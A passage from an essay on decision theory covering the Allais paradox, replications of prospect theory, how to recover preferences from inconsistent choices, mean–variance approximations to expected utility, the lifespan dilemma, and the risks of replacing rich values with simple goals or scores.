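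This can explain the Allais choices. Set the value of nothing at 0 and the value of $500,000 at 1, and let k be the value of $2,500,000. In the 1992 version, the best prize in a gamble gets the weight of its own probability, and the next prize gets the weight of winning at least that much, minus the weight already used. In Gamble 2, the top prize gets w(0.10), or 0.186, and $500,000 gets w(0.99) − w(0.10), or 0.725. Gamble 1 is then better if

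1 > 0.186k + 0.725, which holds when k is below about 1.47.

Gamble 4 is better than Gamble 3 if 0.186k is more than w(0.11), which is 0.195. That holds when k is above about 1.05. Anyone with k between these two limits makes both Allais choices. Under expected utility theory, the first choice requires k to be below 1.1 and the second requires it to be above 1.1.

But the median value function puts k outside this range. Five to the power of 0.88 is about 4.1, so someone with exactly the median estimates would take Gamble 2. The estimates came from gambles over a few hundred dollars at most, and the value people place on millions may well level off faster than that curve.

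### How well the findings replicate

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, adjusting only the currencies and amounts. When they pooled the countries, 94 per cent of the questions replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used to support the theory. When they tested each country separately, 81 per cent of the results on single questions replicated, and 77 per cent of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest finding was the reflection effect, in which people who avoid risks with gains take risks to avoid losses. One of the comparisons for this effect replicated in only 16 per cent of the countries.

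Ruggeri and colleagues also looked at each person's answers to both questions in a comparison. About 44 per cent of these pairs fitted expected utility theory, 47 per cent fitted only prospect theory, and 9 per cent fitted neither. Prospect theory was bound to fit more pairs because it allows every pattern that expected utility theory allows and some others. The better evidence for it is that 47 per cent of pairs departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory allows and 9 per cent in the other, since carelessness alone should have produced about as many departures in each direction.

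These results are strong evidence that many people's choices don't maximise the expected value of one fixed function. Prospect theory assigns numbers to outcomes, but the numbers depend on a reference point, and describing the same choice differently can change that point. It is harder to say what the results show about people's values, and researchers have interpreted them in three ways.

### Stable preferences beneath the errors

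Many economists hold that people have consistent preferences but make mistakes in acting on them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for working out what a person would have chosen without those mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

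Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker worked out a mathematical way to recover a utility function from inconsistent choices. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave conflicting answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor could fit prospect theory to the answers, remove the loss aversion and probability weighting, and use the utility function that remains. If that function describes the patient's values, the standard view needs little revision, because the patient has a utility function that is merely hard to observe.

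The reading is most convincing when the mistake concerns means. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, discusses Bernheim's example of Norma, who prefers apples to pears but picks a box that turns out to hold a pear. Her mistake about the box gives us no reason to doubt that she prefers apples. Similarly, households that buy identical energy from a more expensive supplier presumably want to pay less. But Sunstein points out that people rarely make judgements purely about ends, since even apples are hardly something people want only for their own sake.

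The mug case is different because everyone in the experiment knew what a mug is and how much money was on offer. The two valuations conflict, but nothing in the experiment shows whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification depends on an odd picture of people, in which each person is a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The shell gives the agent poor information and carries out its decisions badly. Economists who use this picture explain errors by psychology, but they don't explain psychologically how the inner agent arrives at consistent preferences. Identifying the agent with slow, deliberate thinking would not be enough. Such thinking probably evolved to assist older, automatic processes, so there is no obvious reason why it should be able to rank everything by itself.

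To test the picture, they imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria that sells fruit and cream cake and chooses whichever is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really prefers.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he might find nothing that determines how to weigh health against enjoyment. He would then have no preference between the two, yet still feel drawn to whichever is at the front of the display. Infante and colleagues see no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. If so, removing every error from Joe's reasoning might not make his choices any less dependent on the display.

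If a rational agent must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of fruit and cake, arbitrarily if necessary. We would learn very little about Joe from that ranking, because he didn't make it up.

Hausman recommends purifying preferences when people's judgement is distorted, but he accepts that sound reasoning need not produce a ranking of every pair of options. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach it criticises. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends the idea behind purification without assuming an inner agent. He appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but it seems to leave the problem of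 choosing between different ways of making the attitudes fit. The Allais choices, for example, don't fit together, and a person could make them fit by giving up either one.

The criticism shows that an inconsistency isn't enough to prove that a consistent preference lies underneath. People may still make mistakes about what they want, and Infante and colleagues accept the example of the energy bills.

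### Preferences formed when someone asks

Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference while answering a question. People asked to price a bet pay more attention to the sums of money, which favours a bet with a small chance of a large prize, while people asked to choose between bets give more weight to the chance of winning. On this view, there may have been no earlier ranking for either answer to distort.

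In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Those with digits in the upper half offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product. Yet almost all the students offered more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

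If preferences form in this way, a utility function can't describe preferences that existed before the question was asked. But the students couldn't have formed just any preference. Although an irrelevant number changed how much they would pay for wine, they still preferred good wine to bad.

### Several motives at once

A third reading is that people have real and fairly stable motives, but no single function combines them. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack that would arrive at a set time a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the delivery time was the same. A worker might want both to enjoy her food and to stay healthy, and her hunger when she chooses may affect how much weight she gives each.

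A person can have several motives and still have a utility function. If health always counted twice as much as enjoyment, for example, the function could add the two, with health given double weight. The difficulty arises when the weights change with the situation. Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman therefore treat seemingly irrational choices as compromises between conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time. They count a change as an improvement only if all of those preferences favour it. In a related account, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory holds that such motives come from learning, which gives people many separate influences on choice, each active only in some contexts.

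The three readings are hard to distinguish using choices alone, and different ones may be right in different cases. Norma made a mistake, the business students probably constructed their prices, and the hungry worker may have had two motives.

### A ranking that uses only consistent choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, look for a ranking that doesn't depend on which reading is correct. They distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that can affect a person's choice but that someone choosing on the person's behalf would ignore. Examples include the order of a list, the time of the decision or an irrelevant number. An option x ranks above y, written x P* y, only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

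Suppose the cafeteria also sells stale rolls. The table shows what Joe picks from each set of options under two displays.

| Options available | Fruit at the front | Cake at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, cake | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit, roll | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake, roll | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit, cake, roll | Fruit | Cake |

Joe never takes the roll when fruit or cake is available, so P* ranks both above the roll. He sometimes takes cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so P* doesn't rank those two against each other. Under each display, his choices fit an ordinary ranking. Bernheim and Rangel prove that in such cases P* ranks one option above another exactly when all of those rankings do.

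P* can't contain a cycle if the person would choose something from any finite set. If x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, then by the definition of P* she couldn't choose any of the three when offered them all, because each has another available option above it. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

P* does not have to be transitive, though. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who picks a over b, b over c, and c over a when offered two options at a time, but picks a when all three are available. Then a P* b and b P* c, but P* doesn't rank a and c, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

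Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* ranks as many pairs of options as possible without ever ranking something a person chose below another available option. The number of pairs matters because a ranking that compared no options would also meet this condition, but it would be useless.

The drawback of P* is that one careless choice can leave two options unranked. Tversky's first student never chose the same way in all 20 trials of any pair, so P* ranks none of his five gambles. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave out choices people made while confused or manipulated. As Infante and colleagues point out, this brings back something close to purification, since the analyst has to decide which choices to discard.

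### What people choose and what they ought to choose

Decision theorists usually defend expected utility theory as an account of how a rational person would choose, whereas the experiments test how people actually choose. The Allais choices are evidence against the theory as a description of people, but they don't refute it as a standard, just as mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. However, the theory can't show that people already have the consistent preferences it recommends.

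Savage thought that someone who provisionally accepts such a standard should study the cases where it seems to go wrong, then decide on reflection whether to keep her first impression or follow the theory. Savage followed the theory, but Allais didn't. If Allais was right, a person can have good reasons for preferences that no utility function represents, and she has no obligation to find one that fits.

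Suppose instead that Savage was right and she ought to be consistent. She could give up her preference for Gamble 4, as he did, or her preference for Gamble 1. She could also become consistent by being indifferent between all outcomes. But her choices conflicted only over how to weigh a small risk against a larger prize, and she always preferred $500,000 to nothing. Given what she wants now, she has no reason to give up her preference for $500,000 over nothing.

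### How much freedom a partial ranking leaves

Joe's choices rule out some utility functions but don't determine a single one. A function is consistent with his ranking if it gives x a higher number than y whenever he ranks x above y (x P* y).

| Function | Fruit | Cake | Roll | Respects the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours fruit | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Favours cake | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Treats them equally | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
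| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Tailored, after he takes the fruit | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The constant function fails because it gives the roll, the fruit and the cake the same utility. The tailored function also fails, because it gives the roll and the cake the same utility although Joe always prefers the cake. Since P* has no cycles, some function respects it over any finite list of options, and that function isn't constant unless P* ranks nothing.

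The functions that pass still attribute more to Joe than his choices support. Even the third, which seems neutral, expresses an indifference that Joe doesn't have. Infante and colleagues suppose that he would pay a small premium for whichever item is at the front. If he were indifferent, a few pence off the cake would make him choose it every time, but in fact he would still take the fruit when it was at the front. Any single function must rank the fruit above, below or equal to the cheaper cake, and his choices support none of these rankings.

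The same applies to amounts. Suppose someone values the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. In either role, she would take the mug over $2 and take $10 over the mug. A utility function that values the mug at $4 or $6 fits the choices she makes in both roles, but one that values it at nothing or at $50 does not. If she wants a single number for a decision, she has to settle on one between $3.12 and $7.12, and she can reasonably do so by reflection, by convention or for convenience.

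## How far a function may be simplified for ease of calculation

Someone who settles on $5 for the mug does so partly because it makes a decision easier. Few people would simplify their utility function to a constant, but many use a simpler function than their values warrant. The remaining disagreement is about how much they can simplify it before it stops representing what they want.

### The case for a simpler model

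Nobody can follow a model that is too hard to calculate. Suppose an investor is choosing among 100 shares to maximise the expected utility of her wealth next year. For an exact answer, she needs the probability of every combination of returns. If each share had only ten possible returns, there would be 10^100 combinations.

In the 1950s, the economist Harry Markowitz introduced a shortcut called mean–variance analysis. The investor compares portfolios using only their mean return and their variance, which measures how spread out the possible returns are by averaging their squared distances from the mean. For 100 shares, she needs 100 means, 100 variances and 4,950 covariances, which measure how much each pair of shares rises and falls together. A computer can easily handle these roughly 5,000 numbers.

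The standard view allows an agent to simplify her utility function to make calculation easier. If an exact calculation would take a week and improve her expected result by £5, she does better by her own utility function if she skips it. But the shortcut may be bad, in which case it "merely gives us the wrong answer at low cost", as Markowitz (1976) wrote in *Markowitz Revisited*.

### Quadratic utility

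One way to justify the shortcut is to assume that the investor's utility function is quadratic, for example

u(w) = w − 0.005w²,

where w is her wealth. The average of w² equals the squared mean plus the variance, so

EU = mean − 0.005 × (mean² + variance).

An agent with quadratic utility needs to consider only the mean and variance of the possible outcomes. This made quadratic utility a popular assumption for a long time.

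But it has strange consequences. Suppose her wealth is 20 and she faces a fair bet that adds or subtracts 10. Her expected utility is 20 − 0.005 × (400 + 100) = 17.5, the same as if she had about 19.38 for certain. The bet is therefore as bad for her as a certain loss of about 0.62. The table compares this with the equivalent loss at other levels of wealth, and for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

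| Wealth | Cost of the bet, quadratic utility | Cost of the bet, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 2.68 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 80 | 2.36 | 0.63 |

With quadratic utility, the bet bothers her almost four times as much when she has 80 as when she has 20. Most people would expect the opposite, since someone with 80 can better afford to lose 10.

Above 100, more money lowers her utility. A wealth of 110 has the same utility as 90, and 200 has the same utility as 0. If she had 80, she would pay to get rid of a free lottery ticket with a prize of 50, because winning would take her to 130 and lower her utility from 48 to 45.5.

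In the mid-1960s, Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt made the first complaint precise. They measured an agent's aversion to small risks by

A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w).

Here u′ is the utility that a little extra money adds, and u″ is the rate at which u′ changes as wealth rises. A small fair bet costs the agent about half its variance times A(w). For the quadratic function, A(w) is 0.01/(1 − 0.01w), which rises from 0.0125 at a wealth of 20 to 0.05 at 80. This rule gives costs of 0.625 and 2.5, close to the exact figures. Arrow and Pratt thought that A(w) should fall as people get richer, as it does for logarithmic utility, where it is 1/w. No risk-averse quadratic function has this property.

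### Why the approximation often works

The two functions in the table almost agree at a wealth of 50 because A(50) is 0.02 for both. An investor with logarithmic utility could therefore use a quadratic function near her present wealth and fit a new one whenever her wealth changed much. If R is her return, she would replace log(1 + R) with R − R²/2.

| Return | Logarithmic utility | Quadratic approximation |
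|---|---|---|
| −50% | −0.693 | −0.625 |
| −30% | −0.357 | −0.345 |
| −10% | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| +10% | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| +30% | 0.262 | 0.255 |
| +50% | 0.405 | 0.375 |
| +150% | 0.916 | 0.375 |

The approximation is very good for returns between about −30 and +30 per cent, and useless for a return of 150 per cent. Whether an investor can rely on it depends on the returns she is likely to get.

Levy and Markowitz (1979), in *Approximating expected utility by a function of mean and variance*, tested such approximations on past returns, including those of 149 mutual funds. For each fund they calculated the exact expected utility and an estimate from the mean and variance alone. The correlation between the two was 0.997 with logarithmic utility, but only about 0.45 with the most risk-averse function they tried, u = −e^(−10(1 + R)).

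Markowitz (1991) argued in *Foundations of Portfolio Theory* that this last function describes a very odd investor. If we rescale it so that breaking even scores −1, a certain return of 10 per cent scores about −0.37, and no gain can score above 0. An even chance of breaking even or making a gain therefore cannot score above −0.5, however large the gain, so this investor would turn it down for a certain 10 per cent.

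Mean–variance analysis is exactly right when utility is quadratic, but it can be nearly right for other utility functions. Critics often say that the method requires quadratic utility or a special distribution of returns. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, replied that they confuse sufficient conditions with necessary ones.

Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, fits a quadratic to any smooth utility function on which each extra pound adds less than the one before. He fits it at the wealth an investor would have if she took no risk, and finds that she should hold risky assets in the same proportions as in Markowitz's method. He then adds the next term of the approximation, which accounts for lopsided returns, and tests the difference on US monthly data from 1926 to 2026. In a portfolio of stocks and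 government bonds, the proportion in stocks rises from 40.2 per cent to at most 41.6 per cent, while the total amount invested changes by 8 to 14 per cent. The simple method is therefore a better guide to the mix of risky assets than to the total amount to invest in them.

### Where mean and variance are not enough

In *General Proof That Diversification Pays*, Samuelson (1967) wrote that there were many reasons to be dissatisfied with an analysis that uses only mean and variance. One is that very different bets can have the same mean and variance.

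Suppose someone with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 30 considers two bets. The first has a 10 per cent chance of losing 27 and otherwise wins 3. The second has a 10 per cent chance of winning 27 and otherwise loses 3. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 81, so the quadratic function above treats either bet as being as bad as a certain loss of 0.58. Under her own function, the first is as bad as a certain loss of 4.04, because it could leave her with only 3, and the second is as bad as a certain loss of 0.91.

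A rule based on mean and variance can lead someone to choose a plainly worse bet. Suppose an investor scores bets by their mean minus a tenth of their variance. A coin toss that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 2.5. If heads pays 20 instead, the mean is 10 and the variance is 100, so the bet scores 0 and she would choose the one with the smaller prize. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) discusses this problem as the Borch paradox. Karl Borch showed that a similar pair of bets exists for any rule that accepts a lower mean in return for a lower variance.

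### The lifespan dilemma

Quadratic utility reaches a maximum and then falls. A more sensible function could keep rising towards a limit. *Constructing a utility function* suggests that utility for money may be bounded, with extra dollars worth nothing beyond some enormous sum such as $10^100. A bound can make calculation easier, but some people want one because unbounded utility can commit an agent to choices that seem absurd.

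The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised the best-known example, *The Lifespan Dilemma*, from an argument by Wei Dai. You start with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a number with ten billion zeros, and a 20 per cent chance of dying within the hour. A powerful being called Omega offers, for one penny, to give you a lifespan with as many zeros as your old lifespan had years, but to cut your chance of survival by a millionth, to 79.99992 per cent.

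Even if your utility is only the logarithm of your lifespan, this trade raises your expected utility from 8 billion to about 0.8 × 10^(10^10), so you accept. Omega then offers the same trade again for free, and you accept for the same reason. After about 2.3 billion trades, your chance of survival is 1 in 10^1000, and you will almost certainly die within the hour. Omega now offers to sell you back your original 80 per cent chance for another penny, which would leave you where you began but two cents poorer.

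Dai's argument doesn't depend on the small steps. Give dying within the hour a utility of 0, and let n be the original lifespan. If utility has no upper limit, then for any probability p, however small, there is some lifespan N for which

p × u(N) > 0.8 × u(n).

An agent who maximises expected utility should then accept near-certain death for a tiny chance of living N years. To refuse, the agent seems to need either to have a bounded utility function or to stop maximising expected utility, as steven0461 and Yudkowsky point out in *Lifespan Dilemma*.

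A bound on utility makes the later trades unattractive. Suppose the original long life has a utility of 0.999, no life can reach a utility of 1, and each trade closes nine tenths of the remaining gap. The first trade then raises the utility of the life by 0.0009, and the second raises it by only 0.00009.

| Trades made | Utility of surviving | Chance of survival | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
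| 0 | 0.999 | 0.8000000 | 0.7992000 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.7999992 | 0.7999192 |
| 2 | 0.99999 | 0.7999984 | 0.7999904 |
| 3 | 0.999999 | 0.7999976 | 0.7999968 |
| 4 | 0.9999999 | 0.7999968 | 0.7999967 |

You should accept three trades and refuse the fourth. After that, you should refuse to cut your chance of survival by another millionth in exchange for any finite lifespan. Someone who loves life may find this as hard to accept as the original dilemma.

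### Whether a person may adopt a bound

Yudkowsky objects that nobody may adopt a bounded utility function merely to escape the dilemma. His slogan is that the utility function is not up for grabs. If you value longer life without limit, maximising a bounded function would only help you succeed by a measure you don't care about. Nesov and Davis, in *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, explain that decision theory is meant to help you win but doesn't specify what counts as winning. The same objection is standard against the constant function, which is much more obviously wrong than a bounded one.

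In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky approached a similar problem by changing the probabilities rather than the values. A stranger asks for $5 and promises to use magical powers to save 10^(10^100) lives. Yudkowsky tentatively favours an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, that the chance of being in a position to affect so many people falls in proportion to their number. A promise to save ten times as many lives is then a tenth as likely to be true, so the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. Yudkowsky still called the problem wide open. The idea also gives little help with Omega's trades, because the odds are fixed in that dilemma.

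A defender of the bound can reply that refusing the trade is evidence that your values were bounded all along. Suppose that, on reflection, you would keep your 80 per cent chance of n years rather than accept a 1 in 10^1000 chance of any longer life. Then for every lifespan N,

u(N) ≤ 0.8 × 10^1000 × u(n).

This is an upper limit, though an enormous one. It follows from your preferences, so you haven't chosen it for convenience. Nesov and Davis allow for this, since they accept that what people thought they wanted may not reflect what they actually wanted.

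Some people seem to have a much lower limit. A blogger on Econlib (2008) imagined a gamble between living forever at his current age and dying instantly and painlessly, and couldn't easily say he would take it if the chance of living forever were below one third. If he prefers his ordinary life to a one-third chance of immortality, immortality is worth less than three times as much to him as his ordinary life. But he thought the main reason for his reluctance might be how much his death would hurt the people he cares about, so his answer doesn't measure only how he values a long life.

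The reply is right that a settled refusal would show that such a limit exists. But many people who refuse the final gamble would also accept every small trade, which is equally good evidence that there is no limit. No utility function fits both the refusal and the trades. As with the Allais choices, a person who wants to be consistent has to give up some of these choices. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post would stop trading at a survival chance of around 79 per cent, and admitted that the exact point was arbitrary. Yudkowsky wrote that the dilemma confused him.

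*Puzzles for Some* defends stopping partway through a series of gambles without a bound on utility. Its speaker sees no need to interpret each choice as an attitude to expected payoffs, so accepting one gamble doesn't commit her to accepting the next. She avoids near-certain death by giving up expected utility as an account of her choices, but she would still need some other way to decide where to stop.

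For ordinary decisions about health or safety, a doctor can use either a bounded or an unbounded utility function, whichever is easier, because the two can assign exactly the same numbers to every lifespan up to 120 years. With Omega's trades, the bound determines the answer, so a person needs a better reason than convenience for adopting it.

### One goal in place of many

A more drastic simplification is to replace all of one's aims with a single goal. John Rawls discussed this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), using the term "dominant end" for an aim to which a person subordinates all her others. Adopting a dominant end is tempting because it seems to turn every hard choice into a calculation of which option serves that end best.

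One of his examples is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who thought the only reason to prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, was that it served God's purposes. Loyola wanted believers to be like the level pans of a balance, ranking most things equally until they knew which served God better.

Rawls thought that dominant ends such as serving God look reasonable mainly because they are vague. Serving God leaves many choices open unless we know what God wants. A more definite end, such as maximising pleasant feeling, would settle more choices, but he thought that caring about nothing else was as unbalanced as caring only about power or wealth. He accepted that a dominant end breaks no principle of rational choice, yet wrote that "it still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad". On the standard view, the more modest objection is that a function with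 one end misdescribes most people, who have many final ends, though someone might really have only one.

Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* makes a related argument about people who think they have found one simple goal that would make a superintelligent machine safe. One example is the goal of increasing complexity. When someone objects that this leaves out a mother's love for her children, a defender of the goal answers that the relationship between parent and child is complicated, so the machine would encourage it.

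Yudkowsky gives two reasons why this fails. First, a machine that really maximised complexity would look for something more complicated than parental love. Second, the defender recommends complexity because it would lead to love, which shows that he values love for its own sake. If complexity were all that mattered to him, he would say that a mother's love is good only because it is complicated, and that it would lose its value if it became simpler.

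Yudkowsky concludes that we shouldn't expect to compress human morality into a simple function, any more than we should expect to compress a large computer file to ten bits, which can distinguish only 1,024 files. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, worries more broadly that any single function runs into difficulty when a system has several goals that can't be reduced to each other.

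A reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that trying to state one's morality in as few values as possible is a useful exercise. Where the short version differed from his actual morality, he often found that his actual morality would benefit from changing. This is a fair point about how people learn what they value, but it depends on comparing the two versions, and someone who just adopted the short one would never find out where they differed.

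### Scores that replace values

People can also end up with a simpler goal without setting out to, which C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and she comes to base her decisions mainly on the simplified version. His examples include someone who buys a step counter to improve her health and ends up caring mainly about her steps, students who come to care about grades instead of learning, and people who come to care about how many likes their posts get.

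The step counter shows how a reasonable shortcut can turn into something worse. Suppose its owner wants to be healthy, enjoy herself and see her friends.

| Her options | Best by her own values | Best by step count |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs or lift | Stairs | Stairs |
| Walk to work or drive | Walk | Walk |
| Swim with a friend or pace the hallway | Swim | Pace |
| Rest a sprained ankle or go for a walk | Rest | Walk |

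If she uses the count only for the first two choices, it saves her some thought and never misleads her, but it starts to mislead her when she uses it for the others. Players also take on simple goals in games, but they usually drop them when the game ends, whereas she wears the counter all day.

Nguyen thinks that much of the appeal of a public score is its clarity. People can see their progress at a glance and compare themselves with others. But a public score has to suit many people at once, so it is unlikely to fit what any one of them cares about. A person who lets the score guide her gives up the chance to adjust her goals to her own life.

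### A test for simplified functions

The cases suggest that a simplified function is a useful approximation if it favours the same options as the person's own values in the choices she will use it for. If it favours different options and she follows it anyway, she has replaced her own goal with another.

The verdicts needn't match perfectly. When they differ, the cost is

EU(her best option) − EU(the option with the highest simplified score),

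with both terms calculated by her own function. She does well to simplify if this cost, averaged over the choices she expects to face, is smaller than the cost of calculating exactly.

For example, suppose an investor with logarithmic utility uses the quadratic function from earlier, and someone offers her 1.5 to take the ±10 bet. At a wealth of 50, she should accept under either function. At 80, she should refuse under the quadratic function, but under her own function accepting is as good as having 80.88 for certain. The simplification therefore doesn't change her decision at 50, but it costs her the equivalent of about 0.88 at 80.

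The constant function fails unless the walker is indifferent between all her options. If she used it and tossed a coin between taking her umbrella, which scores 5, and leaving it, which scores 4, she would lose 0.5 on average compared with always taking it.

A function can also work well on familiar options but fail when someone uses it to search for new ones. The complexity goal may seem to fit parental love quite well, but a powerful search would find something much more complicated that nobody wants. Levy and Markowitz's correlation of 0.997 came from a fixed list of funds, so it didn't rule out a similar problem for an investor who searches for the best possible portfolio. *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984) therefore extended their question to the infinite number of portfolios an investor could build. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility*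 used past returns to compare the best portfolios by logarithmic utility, a common function, with the best by mean and variance. In many cases they were virtually identical, which is reassuring about using mean and variance in place of that function.

Although the test seems to require the complicated function she was trying to avoid, she can check just a sample of choices carefully and use the simplified function for the rest. She can pay special attention to cases where she expects the simplified function to go wrong, such as bets that could ruin her. Where she has no ranking of her own, as with Joe's fruit and cake, the simplified function can't be wrong, so she is free to choose by it.

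The agent also has to judge the simplified function by the values she had before she adopted it. Once the step counter's owner cares only about steps, the count matches what she wants, so it passes when judged by her new values. She may sometimes decide the simple version was right and her old verdict was wrong, as Savage did with the Allais gambles. But she needs a better reason to change her mind than that a score is easier to raise.
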